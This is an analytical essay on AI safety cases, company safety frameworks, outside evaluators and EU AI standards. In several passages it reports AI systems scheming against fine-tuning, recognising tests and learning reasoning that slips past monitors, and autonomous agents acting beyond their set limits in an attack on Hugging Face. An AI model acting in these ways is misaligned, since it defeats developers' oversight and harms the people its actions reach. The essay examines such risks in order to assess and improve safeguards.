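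Engineers who work on safety cases seem to share this doubt. Barrett and colleagues also describe interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. That person had used Bayesian networks, which model how claims depend on one another, and had found experts' estimates useful. Others doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number.

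Bloomfield and Rushby expect Assurance 2.0 to escape the objection because assessors calculate probabilities only after judging the argument sound, and because the calculations are conservative. Checking soundness first does prevent a high number from hiding a broken argument. Conservatism is a weaker defence, because the sum of doubts is conservative about how claims depend on one another but uses the starting probabilities as given. If an expert gives a claim 99% when 80% would be realistic, the result will still be far too high.

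According to Barrett and colleagues, even proponents of these calculations attach little significance to the absolute values for higher-level claims. They recommend using the calculations mainly for less critical systems and for comparing versions of an argument. A regulator therefore couldn't sensibly approve a powerful model on the grounds that its safety case scored 95%.

Barrett and colleagues tried to make starting probabilities more reproducible by polling 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, each playing an expert such as an economist or policy analyst. The instances in this panel were given a summary of one another's answers and could revise their own over up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The panel's later estimates were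 a 67% chance that commercial incentives would discourage developers from shutting down a model and a 19% chance that models would scheme to get around fine-tuning.

Repeated runs gave similar answers, with a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points, so the procedure is repeatable, which human judgement often isn't. This consistency is much weaker evidence that the answers are accurate, because all 50 "experts" are the same model and can share its mistakes. Good calibration on general forecasting questions also doesn't show that the panel can judge flaws in a safety case, and nobody has a set of past AI safety cases with known outcomes to test the panel on.

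Subjective logic has the same gap. Herd and Burton acknowledge that further empirical work must establish how well their results capture the real uncertainty in a test score. The choice of discounting rule is also open to dispute. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013) compared the standard rule with five requirements for judging information from sources of varying reliability, and found that it met only two. Those requirements were about trust between agents, so the rule may still suit test data, but someone would have to show that it does. The rule can also give odd results. If a reviewer had no information about whether the labels were right, the estimated recall would be exactly 50%, because the method counts half of the uncertainty as success.

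One response is to avoid probabilities. Herd and Burton describe a method by Goodenough and colleagues that counts how many of the known defeaters a developer has eliminated. Eliminating three out of five gives a score of 3/5, which explicitly does not mean 60% confidence. The score is easy to check, but it depends on which defeaters people thought of, and a developer could raise it by listing and eliminating trivial ones.

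Another option is to keep the probabilities but use them only to find the weakest part of an argument. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend "what if" experiments with a range of values. In the recall example, checking 10,000 labels instead of 1,000, with the same error rate, would raise the estimate from 98.76% to 98.85%. Cutting the uncertainty about representativeness from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 99.20%. The exact figures may be wrong, but a developer who can fund one more study would have good reason to check whether the test data resemble real use.

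## Does following a company's own safety framework show that its model is safe?

Frontier AI developers often judge their models against a safety framework they wrote themselves. Such a framework lists capabilities that could cause severe harm, sets a threshold for each, and prescribes safeguards for any model that crosses one. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

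A developer that has followed its framework can make the guideline-based argument from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, which has two premises: the system follows the framework, and no system that follows it poses unacceptable risk. The conclusion follows deductively, so the only doubt is about the premises. An auditor can usually check the first premise from the company's records, but a single dangerous model built under the framework would refute the second. If a reviewer is 99% confident in the first premise and 70% confident in the second, the sum-of-doubts method guarantees only 69% confidence in the conclusion, and a perfect audit would raise that to 70%.

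The catalogue's general advice is that deduction needs stable premises and is rarely enough for emergent behaviour. It also lists the guideline-based argument under a second heading, among arguments used more to gain acceptance from institutions and auditors than to demonstrate any new reduction in risk. Using the argument this way is harmless as long as nobody treats the result as evidence of safety.

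### Checkable rules and promised outcomes

Some frameworks make it much harder than others to show that a compliant model is safe. For example, a framework might allow the release of any model that scores below 31% on a virology test. An auditor can confirm the score in an afternoon, but someone still has to show that models scoring below 31% are safe.

A framework can instead require an outcome. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model with such safeguards is safe enough in that respect almost by definition, so the second premise is easy to support. But confirming compliance now requires showing that the safeguards work, which is the hard part of the safety case.

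Buhl and colleagues see a use for outcome wording, because very specific promises may not suit future models that people still understand poorly. The danger is that a company shows it kept specific promises, such as running the required tests and having the right committee meet, calls this compliance, and then draws a conclusion that only the outcome wording supports.

A company may also have more than one framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet new legal requirements, applies to models it has released and only in some cases to models it uses internally. Anyone who claims that OpenAI followed "its framework" therefore has to specify which one.

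### Why does the threshold sit where it does?

Buhl and colleagues argue that showing a developer followed its framework is not enough for a safety case. The developer must also explain why following it avoids unacceptable risk. This includes justifying its capability thresholds and arguing that systems below them are safe enough to deploy in the chosen way.

A safety argument can easily leave its risk threshold unjustified. In an invented example from *A Structured Approach*, an organisation accepts a system because its risk score of 0.18 is below the organisation's threshold of 0.25. The example doesn't explain why the threshold is 0.25. The same researchers reviewed 112 studies and found that underspecified criteria for acceptable risk were a recurring shortcoming.

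OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set the threshold this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. That is a sensible way to divide attention, but it does not show that a model capable of killing 500 people is safe to release. OpenAI says that its other safeguards deal with many smaller harms, so a safety case that relied on the framework would also need evidence about those safeguards.

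The choice of which capabilities to track also needs a justification. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk from it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. In April 2025, biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met these criteria. Long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards and sandbagging did not yet meet them, but OpenAI thought they could pose risks of severe harm and assigned them to research.

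A company that has to run tests will prefer to track risks it can measure. But a risk can be just as large when nobody can measure it, and the second premise covers unmeasured risks too. In July 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The attack took hacking skill, which OpenAI tracked. It also involved agents acting outside the limits set for them, which is closer to the topics the company had set aside for research instead of tracking.

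### How good is the evidence for a threshold?

A developer can justify a threshold with threat models, expert judgement, experiments on people and forecasts. None of these is currently strong enough to support the second premise on its own.

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, by what route, and where an AI model would make a difference. Without one, a threshold is just a test score with no clear link to harm. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues expect an externally verified report on how the developer identified the risks. Verification can catch an omission that another expert would recognise, but it protects much less against a route to harm that no expert has thought of.

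Experts can estimate how capable a model must be before it matters to an attacker. Buhl and colleagues say the developer should disclose the method, the experts' names and the results. *A Structured Approach* adds that the experts should be diverse, their reasoning transparent, and their uncertainty and disagreement explicit. These conditions open the judgement to criticism, but experts get almost no feedback on whether they were right about catastrophes that have never happened. OpenAI's thresholds for its newest biology tests have this weakness, since they rest partly on a survey of 14 specialists.

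A human uplift study provides the most direct evidence. Researchers give one group of people an AI model and another group only the internet, set both the same task, and compare how many succeed. But such studies need many participants to rule out a dangerous effect. Suppose 2 of 40 novices succeed with the internet alone and 4 of 40 succeed with the model. The measured uplift is 5 percentage points, but the rough 95% interval runs from about −6 to +16. A developer could truthfully report no statistically significant uplift even if the model actually raised the success rate from 5% to 20%.

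A larger trial would narrow the interval but would still measure only one model. To set a threshold, researchers need to know how uplift changes as test scores rise, which requires trials of several models on either side of the proposed threshold. Evidence of this kind has not yet settled the question. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, when Anthropic looked back on its framework in 2026, it reported that the policy had not produced a consensus about how risky particular models were, and that biology was especially unclear.

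Forecasts matter because a model can improve after its assessment. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer for a year of better prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. Once improvements exceed the buffer, the developer has to write a new safety case. A company also needs a margin for the next model, and the size of that margin depends heavily on the forecast. AISI first estimated that the length of cyber tasks doubles every eight months, then revised this to 4.7 months. These rates imply growth over a year by factors of 2.8 and 5.9. A company that set its margin by the first estimate would have needed one twice as large three months later.

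On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that thresholds be based instead on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. To go beyond the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that it can still monitor its models, because OpenAI has found more capable models harder to monitor.

That is a reason to have a threshold, but the case for basing it on perplexity is less convincing. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, notes that outsiders cannot verify the perplexity values OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques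 such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ considerably in what they can do. Even with a perfect measure, showing at what value monitoring starts to fail would require data from many models.

### What the companies now argue

Since February 2026, Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has required Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the danger from its models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is organised much like a safety case. It makes eight main claims about the threat of a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. These include that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that "threat modeling is sufficient".

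The claim about threat modelling is the kind of side-claim that developers often leave out. Writing it down lets a critic challenge it by identifying any important route to harm that Anthropic overlooked.

Another of the eight claims is that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and which nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it in four ways:

| Basis for the judgement | How unlikely Anthropic considers such misalignment on this basis |
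|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The particular training these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

None of the four is enough to justify "very unlikely" by itself. Together they can be, but only if they are reasonably independent. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed misalignment in them. If Anthropic judged both the old and the new models with similar tests, and models can recognise when they are being tested, the first and last rows could be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

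The Risk Report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude may well find mistakes in the reasoning, but as Anthropic's own model, it is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer of whether Claude models can be trusted.

OpenAI now uses the term "safety case" for its own work. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expected it to be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

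The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not internal use or release. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and store tamper-proof records of what agents did. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model might then learn to write reasoning that gets past the monitors.

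Most of these recommendations are practices, so following them supports a compliance claim. An auditor can easily check what a grader sees. Showing that the model's reasoning then stays informative enough for a monitor to catch a dangerous plan requires an experiment, because this is an efficacy claim. Researchers could train models with and without the rule about what graders see, prompt them to misbehave, and compare how often the monitor notices. OpenAI also recommends live monitoring with high recall, which means catching most misaligned actions. A safety case would have to state the recall, explain how the testers measured it, and show why it is high enough.

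OpenAI has proposed that several senior managers review each safety case and that any of them be able to veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report. Under the proposal, the managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alarm in time.

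By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases as an internal process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model can move from research to use by employees, and another before release. The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is good evidence that the reviews can stop a release, but it is not evidence that the standards are strict enough.

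Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, also relies on internal approval. When a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan. Their approval shows that senior people accepted the plan, but an outside reviewer would still need to see their reasons.

Companies also publish system cards with their models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives test scores, which are primary evidence that the model is below a threshold. It also explains where some thresholds came from, which gives a little support for the thresholds themselves.

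### Which claims do outsiders check?

Anthropic's policy provides for external review of Risk Reports. According to the company's change log, since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request such a review and must approve the reviewers. This makes it harder for management to pick a friendly reviewer. According to thezvi's October summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology of a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. A reviewer can reasonably hold both views, but METR's agreement then supports the conclusion more than the argument Anthropic gave for it.

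OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what each will do:

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage this, that strong tests do not elicit it, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.
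- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests missed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to documentation from its safety cases.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

As thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments, so the first premise of the guideline-based argument will have no outside check. The assignments also don't cover where the capability thresholds should sit, which would bear on the second premise. The assessors will instead test claims about the models and about the quality of the evidence. This is arguably more useful for a safety case, because a finding that monitors miss covert sabotage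 would matter whether or not the framework required anyone to look for it.

The value of the findings depends on how much access the evaluators had. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". But according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

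OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the final report, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If the final report doesn't mention a topic, that is therefore only weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

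### The author of a standard can revise it

Company frameworks have advantages. A company can write one in months, while international committees take years, and can correct it as soon as an incident exposes a gap. The same rules apply to all its frontier models, so a team cannot easily invent its own for a favourite project. Above all, the company decides what it will do before it has a finished model and customers waiting. METR compared three early frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and all three set conditions for halting development and deployment. But the developers also reserved the right to update their policies as they learned more.

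A company can change its own safety framework, as Anthropic did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that Anthropic would no longer halt a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Anthropic attributed the change to the pace of AI progress and the lack of federal regulation in the United States.

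Under the earlier policy, complying with the framework at least meant that a model had safeguards Anthropic considered adequate. Under the new one, Anthropic could comply and still go ahead without such safeguards because a rival had already done so. The second premise of the guideline-based argument would then be false by Anthropic's own assessment.

The remaining argument is comparative, that the model adds little danger to a world that already contains one like it. That may be a reasonable basis for a company's decision, but it is a different claim from saying that the model is safe enough. Suppose a competitor's model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and a second company releases one that is just as dangerous. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year rises to almost 2%.

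GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. It adds that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react. thezvi also gives Anthropic credit for admitting the change in advance, but objects that people had relied on the old promises and that breaking them makes future agreements between companies harder. For a safety case, both points imply that a promise its author can withdraw is weak support for claims about the future. The Risk Reports are better evidence than the promise was because they make claims about particular models.

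Even after dropping the commitment, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, as its chief executive announced on 30 November 2026 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Both companies gave something up by pausing, which is evidence that they take the risks seriously. But a reviewer assessing a model today cannot assume that the same executives would make the same choice next year if a competitor were ahead.

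Smaller revisions are easier to overlook. By 8 July, Anthropic's policy was at version 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026), and the August Risk Report lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Companies should update thresholds when they learn more, and listing the changes lets others challenge them. A reviewer can then apply the old threshold to the new model. If the model passes under both versions, the revision doesn't affect the conclusion. If it passes only under the new one, the conclusion depends on the company's reasons for the change, and those reasons need their own evidence.

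## Could new AI standards make the longer argument unnecessary?

When an outside committee controls a standard, a company can't revise it as a model approaches a threshold, the way it could revise its own framework. If such a standard fitted AI systems, and there was evidence that following it made the systems safe, a developer could return to the short argument that ends with a certificate. Standards bodies have published several documents for AI. So far, compliance with the ones about organisations tells you little about any particular model, and the main ones about products still require developers to write the longer argument.

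### What each document can support

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. To earn a certificate, a company has to show, among other things, that it assesses AI risks, makes somebody responsible for them, audits its own work and corrects what goes wrong. This partly supports the claim that a safety case will stay valid after changes, because an auditor can check that someone is responsible for repeating the tests. But like other management standards, it certifies the organisation rather than the model, and it sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. A company could release a dangerous model and keep its certificate, as long as it had followed its own process for deciding to release it.

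EN 18286, the first standard written to support the EU's AI Act, is of the same kind. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement from the two European bodies that published the standard, it covers the quality management system of any organisation that provides AI systems, including governance, documentation and control of the life cycle. Separate standards will cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

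Two other documents apply to products. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers autonomous vehicles and similar products. In *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, a paper on the official approval of AI safety components, Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) explain that both require an assurance argument, which is their term for a safety case. They consider it insufficient to check AI against long lists of requirements. Compliance with UL 4600 therefore can't replace the longer argument, because producing the argument is part of complying. A certificate could still save a reviewer effort if the certifier had judged whether the argument was sound, not just whether it was complete.

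Locherer and colleagues also recommend safety performance indicators, which ISO/PAS 8800 includes under another name. These monitor whether a claim in the argument still holds once the product is in use. In the example Locherer and colleagues give, a system that detects people raises an alarm if it misses a person in five successive video frames. Suppose the safety case assumed that the system misses a person in 1% of frames and that the misses are unrelated. Five misses in a row would then occur about once in ten years of continuous video at 30 frames a second. If this happens in the first week, the assumption is almost certainly wrong, perhaps because fog affects every frame at once, and the developer has to find the cause.

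The University of York's methods are guidance, not standards. Lloyd’s Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* lists the three that its BIG argument builds on, two of which concern safety engineering. Habli and colleagues describe what each contributes:

- AMLAS is for a model trained for one purpose, such as recognising pedestrians. Developers use it to justify their training and test data, and the safety requirements and measures they apply to the model.
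- SACE is for the wider system around the model. It covers the hazards and the controls on them, such as backup components, monitoring and human oversight.
- BIG joins these to an ethical argument about trade-offs, for instance between safety and privacy, and adds a part for general-purpose models. For that part, only preliminary templates and examples had begun to emerge in 2025.

The table sets the documents against the further claims that a reviewer needs.

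| Document | Further claims it can help support | What somebody still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 | Continued validity after changes | That a particular model is safe |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Coverage of remaining hazards, validity of measurements and continued validity, for AI in vehicles | That the argument is sound and its evidence good |
| UL 4600 | The same three claims, for a whole autonomous product | The same, including that the developer chose an acceptable level of risk |
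| AMLAS | Validity of measurements | That the model's requirements cover the hazards of the system it is part of |
| SACE | Coverage of remaining hazards | That the controls work in real use |
| BIG | Applicability, because it ties the argument to a setting, and the claims that AMLAS and SACE support | That the evidence about a general-purpose model holds in that setting |

None of these documents can establish its own efficacy.

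### What the EU's presumption of conformity settles

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables* reproduces the EU AI Act's rule on harmonised standards. If a high-risk AI system or a general-purpose model conforms to such a standard, the law presumes that it meets the Act's requirements, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". High-risk systems include those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

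A standard gains this status when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC first write and publish the standard, and the Commission then checks that its substance accurately reflects the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Once the standard is cited, an authority that believes a company following it is breaking the law has to show that this is so. Companies gain legal certainty, and authorities can concentrate on companies that chose another way to show compliance.

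EN 18286 shows how little the presumption of conformity has to do with a model's safety. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A company that already followed it in September gained the presumption in October without changing its models. The presumption is also narrow. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that it covers Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. A company can't use it to show that its data are adequate or its system accurate, which other articles require.

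The Commission's review is reasonable evidence that the standard matches the Act, but it doesn't test whether companies that follow the standard build safer systems. In a safety case, the presumption can therefore be enough to support the claim "this company meets its legal duty on quality management", but it doesn't support the claim that the system is safe.

EU law itself does not rely on standards alone for the machine-learning parts that keep machinery safe. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has its own presumption of conformity, but Locherer and colleagues explain that a notified body, an outside assessor authorised by the state, must still examine safety components that use machine learning. Under the AI Act's procedures, that body can look at the training data, ask for more evidence and get access to the model. (Their account predates the July 2026 amendments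 to both laws, which may have changed details.)

They found no concrete, systematic method for such assessments that notified bodies accept, and they see the safety case as the missing method. An assessor could test its claims and evidence one at a time, without testing the complete system. That would save a lot of work, but it could miss faults in the steps between claims, so the assessor would also have to examine the side-claims.

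### Late standards and later duties

The standards have taken longer than the EU planned. In *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN and CENELEC announced exceptional measures to make the main AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that the measures also cut the number of stages before publication, and that several members of the technical committee warned this could undermine consensus.

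Losing consensus would also weaken the standards as evidence. In rail, the main reason to trust a code of practice is that many engineers recognise it after long use. A new AI standard can't have been in use for long. If a small group also finishes it in a hurry, fewer people will have checked it for mistakes.

Lawmakers responded by moving the deadlines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. Its text in the Official Journal of the European Union names the delayed preparation of standards as one reason why the burden on companies was heavier than expected. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

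- **2 December 2027** for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

These dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. By early December 2026, EN 18286 had become the first harmonised standard for the Act to be cited in the Official Journal. If the standard on risk management, for example, is still missing in December 2027, a recruitment software company will have to explain for itself why its risk management meets the Act, which would mean writing something close to a safety case for that requirement.

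The deadlines also mean that a system's legal status can depend on when it was launched rather than on how safe it is. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally subject to the new duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The same recruitment software could be exempt if its supplier launched it in November 2027 but covered if the launch slipped to January 2028.

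### What the Code of Practice asks developers to justify

The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Until a harmonised standard exists for these models, developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply, but following it does not give them the presumption of conformity. The Code's safety chapter is for developers of the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm that the Act calls "systemic risk".

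Part of the Code resembles a management standard. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis, examines Commitment 8, which covers who manages systemic risk within a company. The company must assign four responsibilities: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. It describes this division in its safety framework. It must also give those responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

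The analysis turns the division of responsibilities into a detailed checklist, so an auditor could verify much of it from an organisation chart and a budget. That evidence would support a claim that somebody inside the company can challenge a release, but it wouldn't show that a decision to allow a release was right.

The version of the Code published in July 2025 also requires a developer to report why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed, and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. A certificate leaves out this reasoning. A developer can meet the reporting requirement by giving a detailed justification, but the regulator still has to decide whether the justification is sound.

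Most of the longer argument is therefore still needed under the Code, which tells developers to make it and gives the regulator grounds to demand it. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for breaking their duties under the Act.

### What would an auditor audit against?

An Illinois law will require annual independent audits of AI developers from 2028. The value of a favourable report will depend on the criteria the auditor uses.

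Auditors can check whether a developer kept the promises in its own safety framework, but the developer will have set the criteria. Auditing against ISO/IEC 42001 makes companies easier to compare, but it assesses how they manage AI. Examining the safety case for each important model would come closest to assessing safety, but two competent auditors could disagree about the same case because no standard specifies how much evidence is enough for a frontier model.

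Auditors could give separate opinions on compliance and adequacy. An auditor might find that a developer ran every test its framework requires, but that there is too little evidence that the pass mark for the biology test separates safe models from dangerous ones. A single verdict of "passed" would hide the second finding. A developer that releases a model every two months could also release six between annual audits, so the auditor would need to check how the developer reassesses each one.

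### Rules or safety cases?

A regulator could tell developers exactly which tests and safeguards to use, or let them choose their own and require them to argue that they have done enough. Buhl and colleagues compare the two approaches.

Rules have some advantages over safety cases. An inspector can usually tell quickly whether a company ran a required test, and two inspectors will probably agree. The developer knows in advance what the law demands. Outsiders can read the rule, criticise it, and see whether the regulator enforces it. A safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and its approval depends on the regulator's judgement, so the public may have no way of finding out if the regulator is too lenient with a powerful company.

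Rules are less open to scrutiny when they take the form of technical standards, though. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to improve transparency around the development of AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A complainant to her office had asked which transparency rules apply to CEN and CENELEC, and how varied the experts on their AI committee are. People can criticise a published requirement without knowing who proposed it, but they will find it harder to tell whether the committee chose it because it works or because its members could already meet it.

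The argument for safety cases starts from the limits of what regulators know. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, as part of a move from checking compliance to setting goals. Habli and colleagues explain that the regulator can set the goal, but the people who develop and run the system know best how to reach it, especially in a fast-changing industry where detailed standards fall behind. A bad rule can also lock in a poor practice, and developers have little incentive to do better than the rule requires.

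Some common arguments favour neither rules nor safety cases. Companies can exploit loopholes in a rule, but they can also get a weak safety case past a tired reviewer. Industry can lobby the people who write rules or win over the people who review cases. Rules cost the regulator more to write and less to check, and the reverse may be true of safety cases.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that safety cases suit frontier AI because experts don't yet know which precise actions reliably reduce the risk, developers know more than regulators do, and there are only a few developers, all fairly rich. But they are unsure whether the number of developers will stay small. If dozens of companies could build such models, regulators might not have enough skilled reviewers, and even imperfect rules would look more attractive.

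Neither side has good evidence that its approach prevents accidents. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge little empirical evidence for safety cases, though most practitioners consider them effective. Habli and colleagues, who have spent much of their careers on safety cases, report that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, without proof of their worth. They also warn that a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise. An approved safety case doesn't prove that a system is safe, any more than compliance with a standard does. The better reason to require one for frontier models is that nobody has an adequate rule to replace it, and a written argument at least gives critics specific claims to challenge.

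A regulator could also set rules requiring evaluators to keep complete records and test a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and still make the developer argue that the results show the model is safe enough.

### Turning proven practices into rules

Buhl and colleagues suggest that the balance between safety cases and rules could shift over time. Regulators would use safety cases for the most advanced models, identify the practices that work best, and turn them into rules for later models of similar capability. Because the most advanced models would keep improving, the rules would lag behind them.

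Suppose several developers' cyber safety cases rely on the same test, in which an outside team with a fixed budget fine-tunes the model on hacking tasks and the model still fails at them. A regulator might then allow any later model with the same result to be sold without a full cyber safety case, but would need to justify that rule.

The regulator would need evidence that the practice detects dangerous models. Researchers could test this by applying it to models known to have the dangerous skill and counting how many it catches. A lack of incidents with the earlier models wouldn't be enough, since perhaps nobody tried to misuse them.

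The regulator could then use the rule and the full safety case side by side for a while, and count the models that pass the rule but have a problem the full assessment finds. Suppose there are none. If the models are independent and resemble later ones, the regulator can be 95% confident of the following:

| Models that passed the rule, with no missed problem | The rule misses a problem in at most |
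|---|---|
| 10 | 26% of such models |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

Regulators may wait years for 30 suitable models, and the real figures will be worse because many of those models will be variants of one another. The full assessment could also miss the same problems as the rule. A cautious regulator would therefore begin with models that fail the test by a wide margin, because a moderate error in the test matters less for them.

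Somebody also has to show that the later model is similar to the earlier one. Two models with the same test score may need different safeguards if one runs only on the developer's computers and anyone can download the other. The test would need a larger budget as the tools around models improve.

The rule should therefore state the capability range, type of access and tools that its evidence covers, and it should have an expiry date. A new technique that draws more capability out of existing models would be a reason to withdraw the rule early. Developers whose models fall outside the rule's limits would go back to writing a full safety case.

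## Where may the argument stop?

Evidence that a standard works needs backing too. A hospital might cite a study in which compliant note-summarising software made fewer serious errors than non-compliant software. A sceptic can ask whether the hospitals in the study recorded their errors reliably. If an auditor checked the records, the sceptic can ask what makes the auditor reliable.

A chain of backing can go on forever, run in a circle or stop. Nobody can finish an endless chain, and a circular one supports nothing. For example, experts might vouch for a standard when the main sign of their expertise is a certificate under that same standard. So every safety case has to stop somewhere, as Toulmin accepted for arguments in general, and a reviewer can only ask for a good reason to stop there.

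### Doubts that would change the decision

*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) sets the strictest condition for ending the argument. It requires a justification to be "indefeasible", meaning that the developer has answered doubts until no credible one remains that could change the decision to deploy the system.

This makes the stopping point depend on the decision. Suppose the hospital's study found that compliant software made a fifth as many serious errors. If correcting for patchy records could at worst raise that to a quarter, the hospital would buy the software either way and doesn't need to check the records. If better records might eliminate the difference, it has to check them.

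Bloomfield and Rushby sort defeaters into only two kinds, rebutting and undercutting, and count inadequate evidence as undercutting. In one of their examples, an engineer claims that a system is reliable because it passed a certain number of tests. But almost any system will eventually pass that many if the engineer ignores the failures. The engineer has to claim and show that the passes came in succession and that there were no other failures.

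A developer who investigates a defeater may show that the doubt was mistaken, add an assumption the argument had left out, or find a real flaw and change the argument or the system. In each case the developer keeps a record, so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can see the answer.

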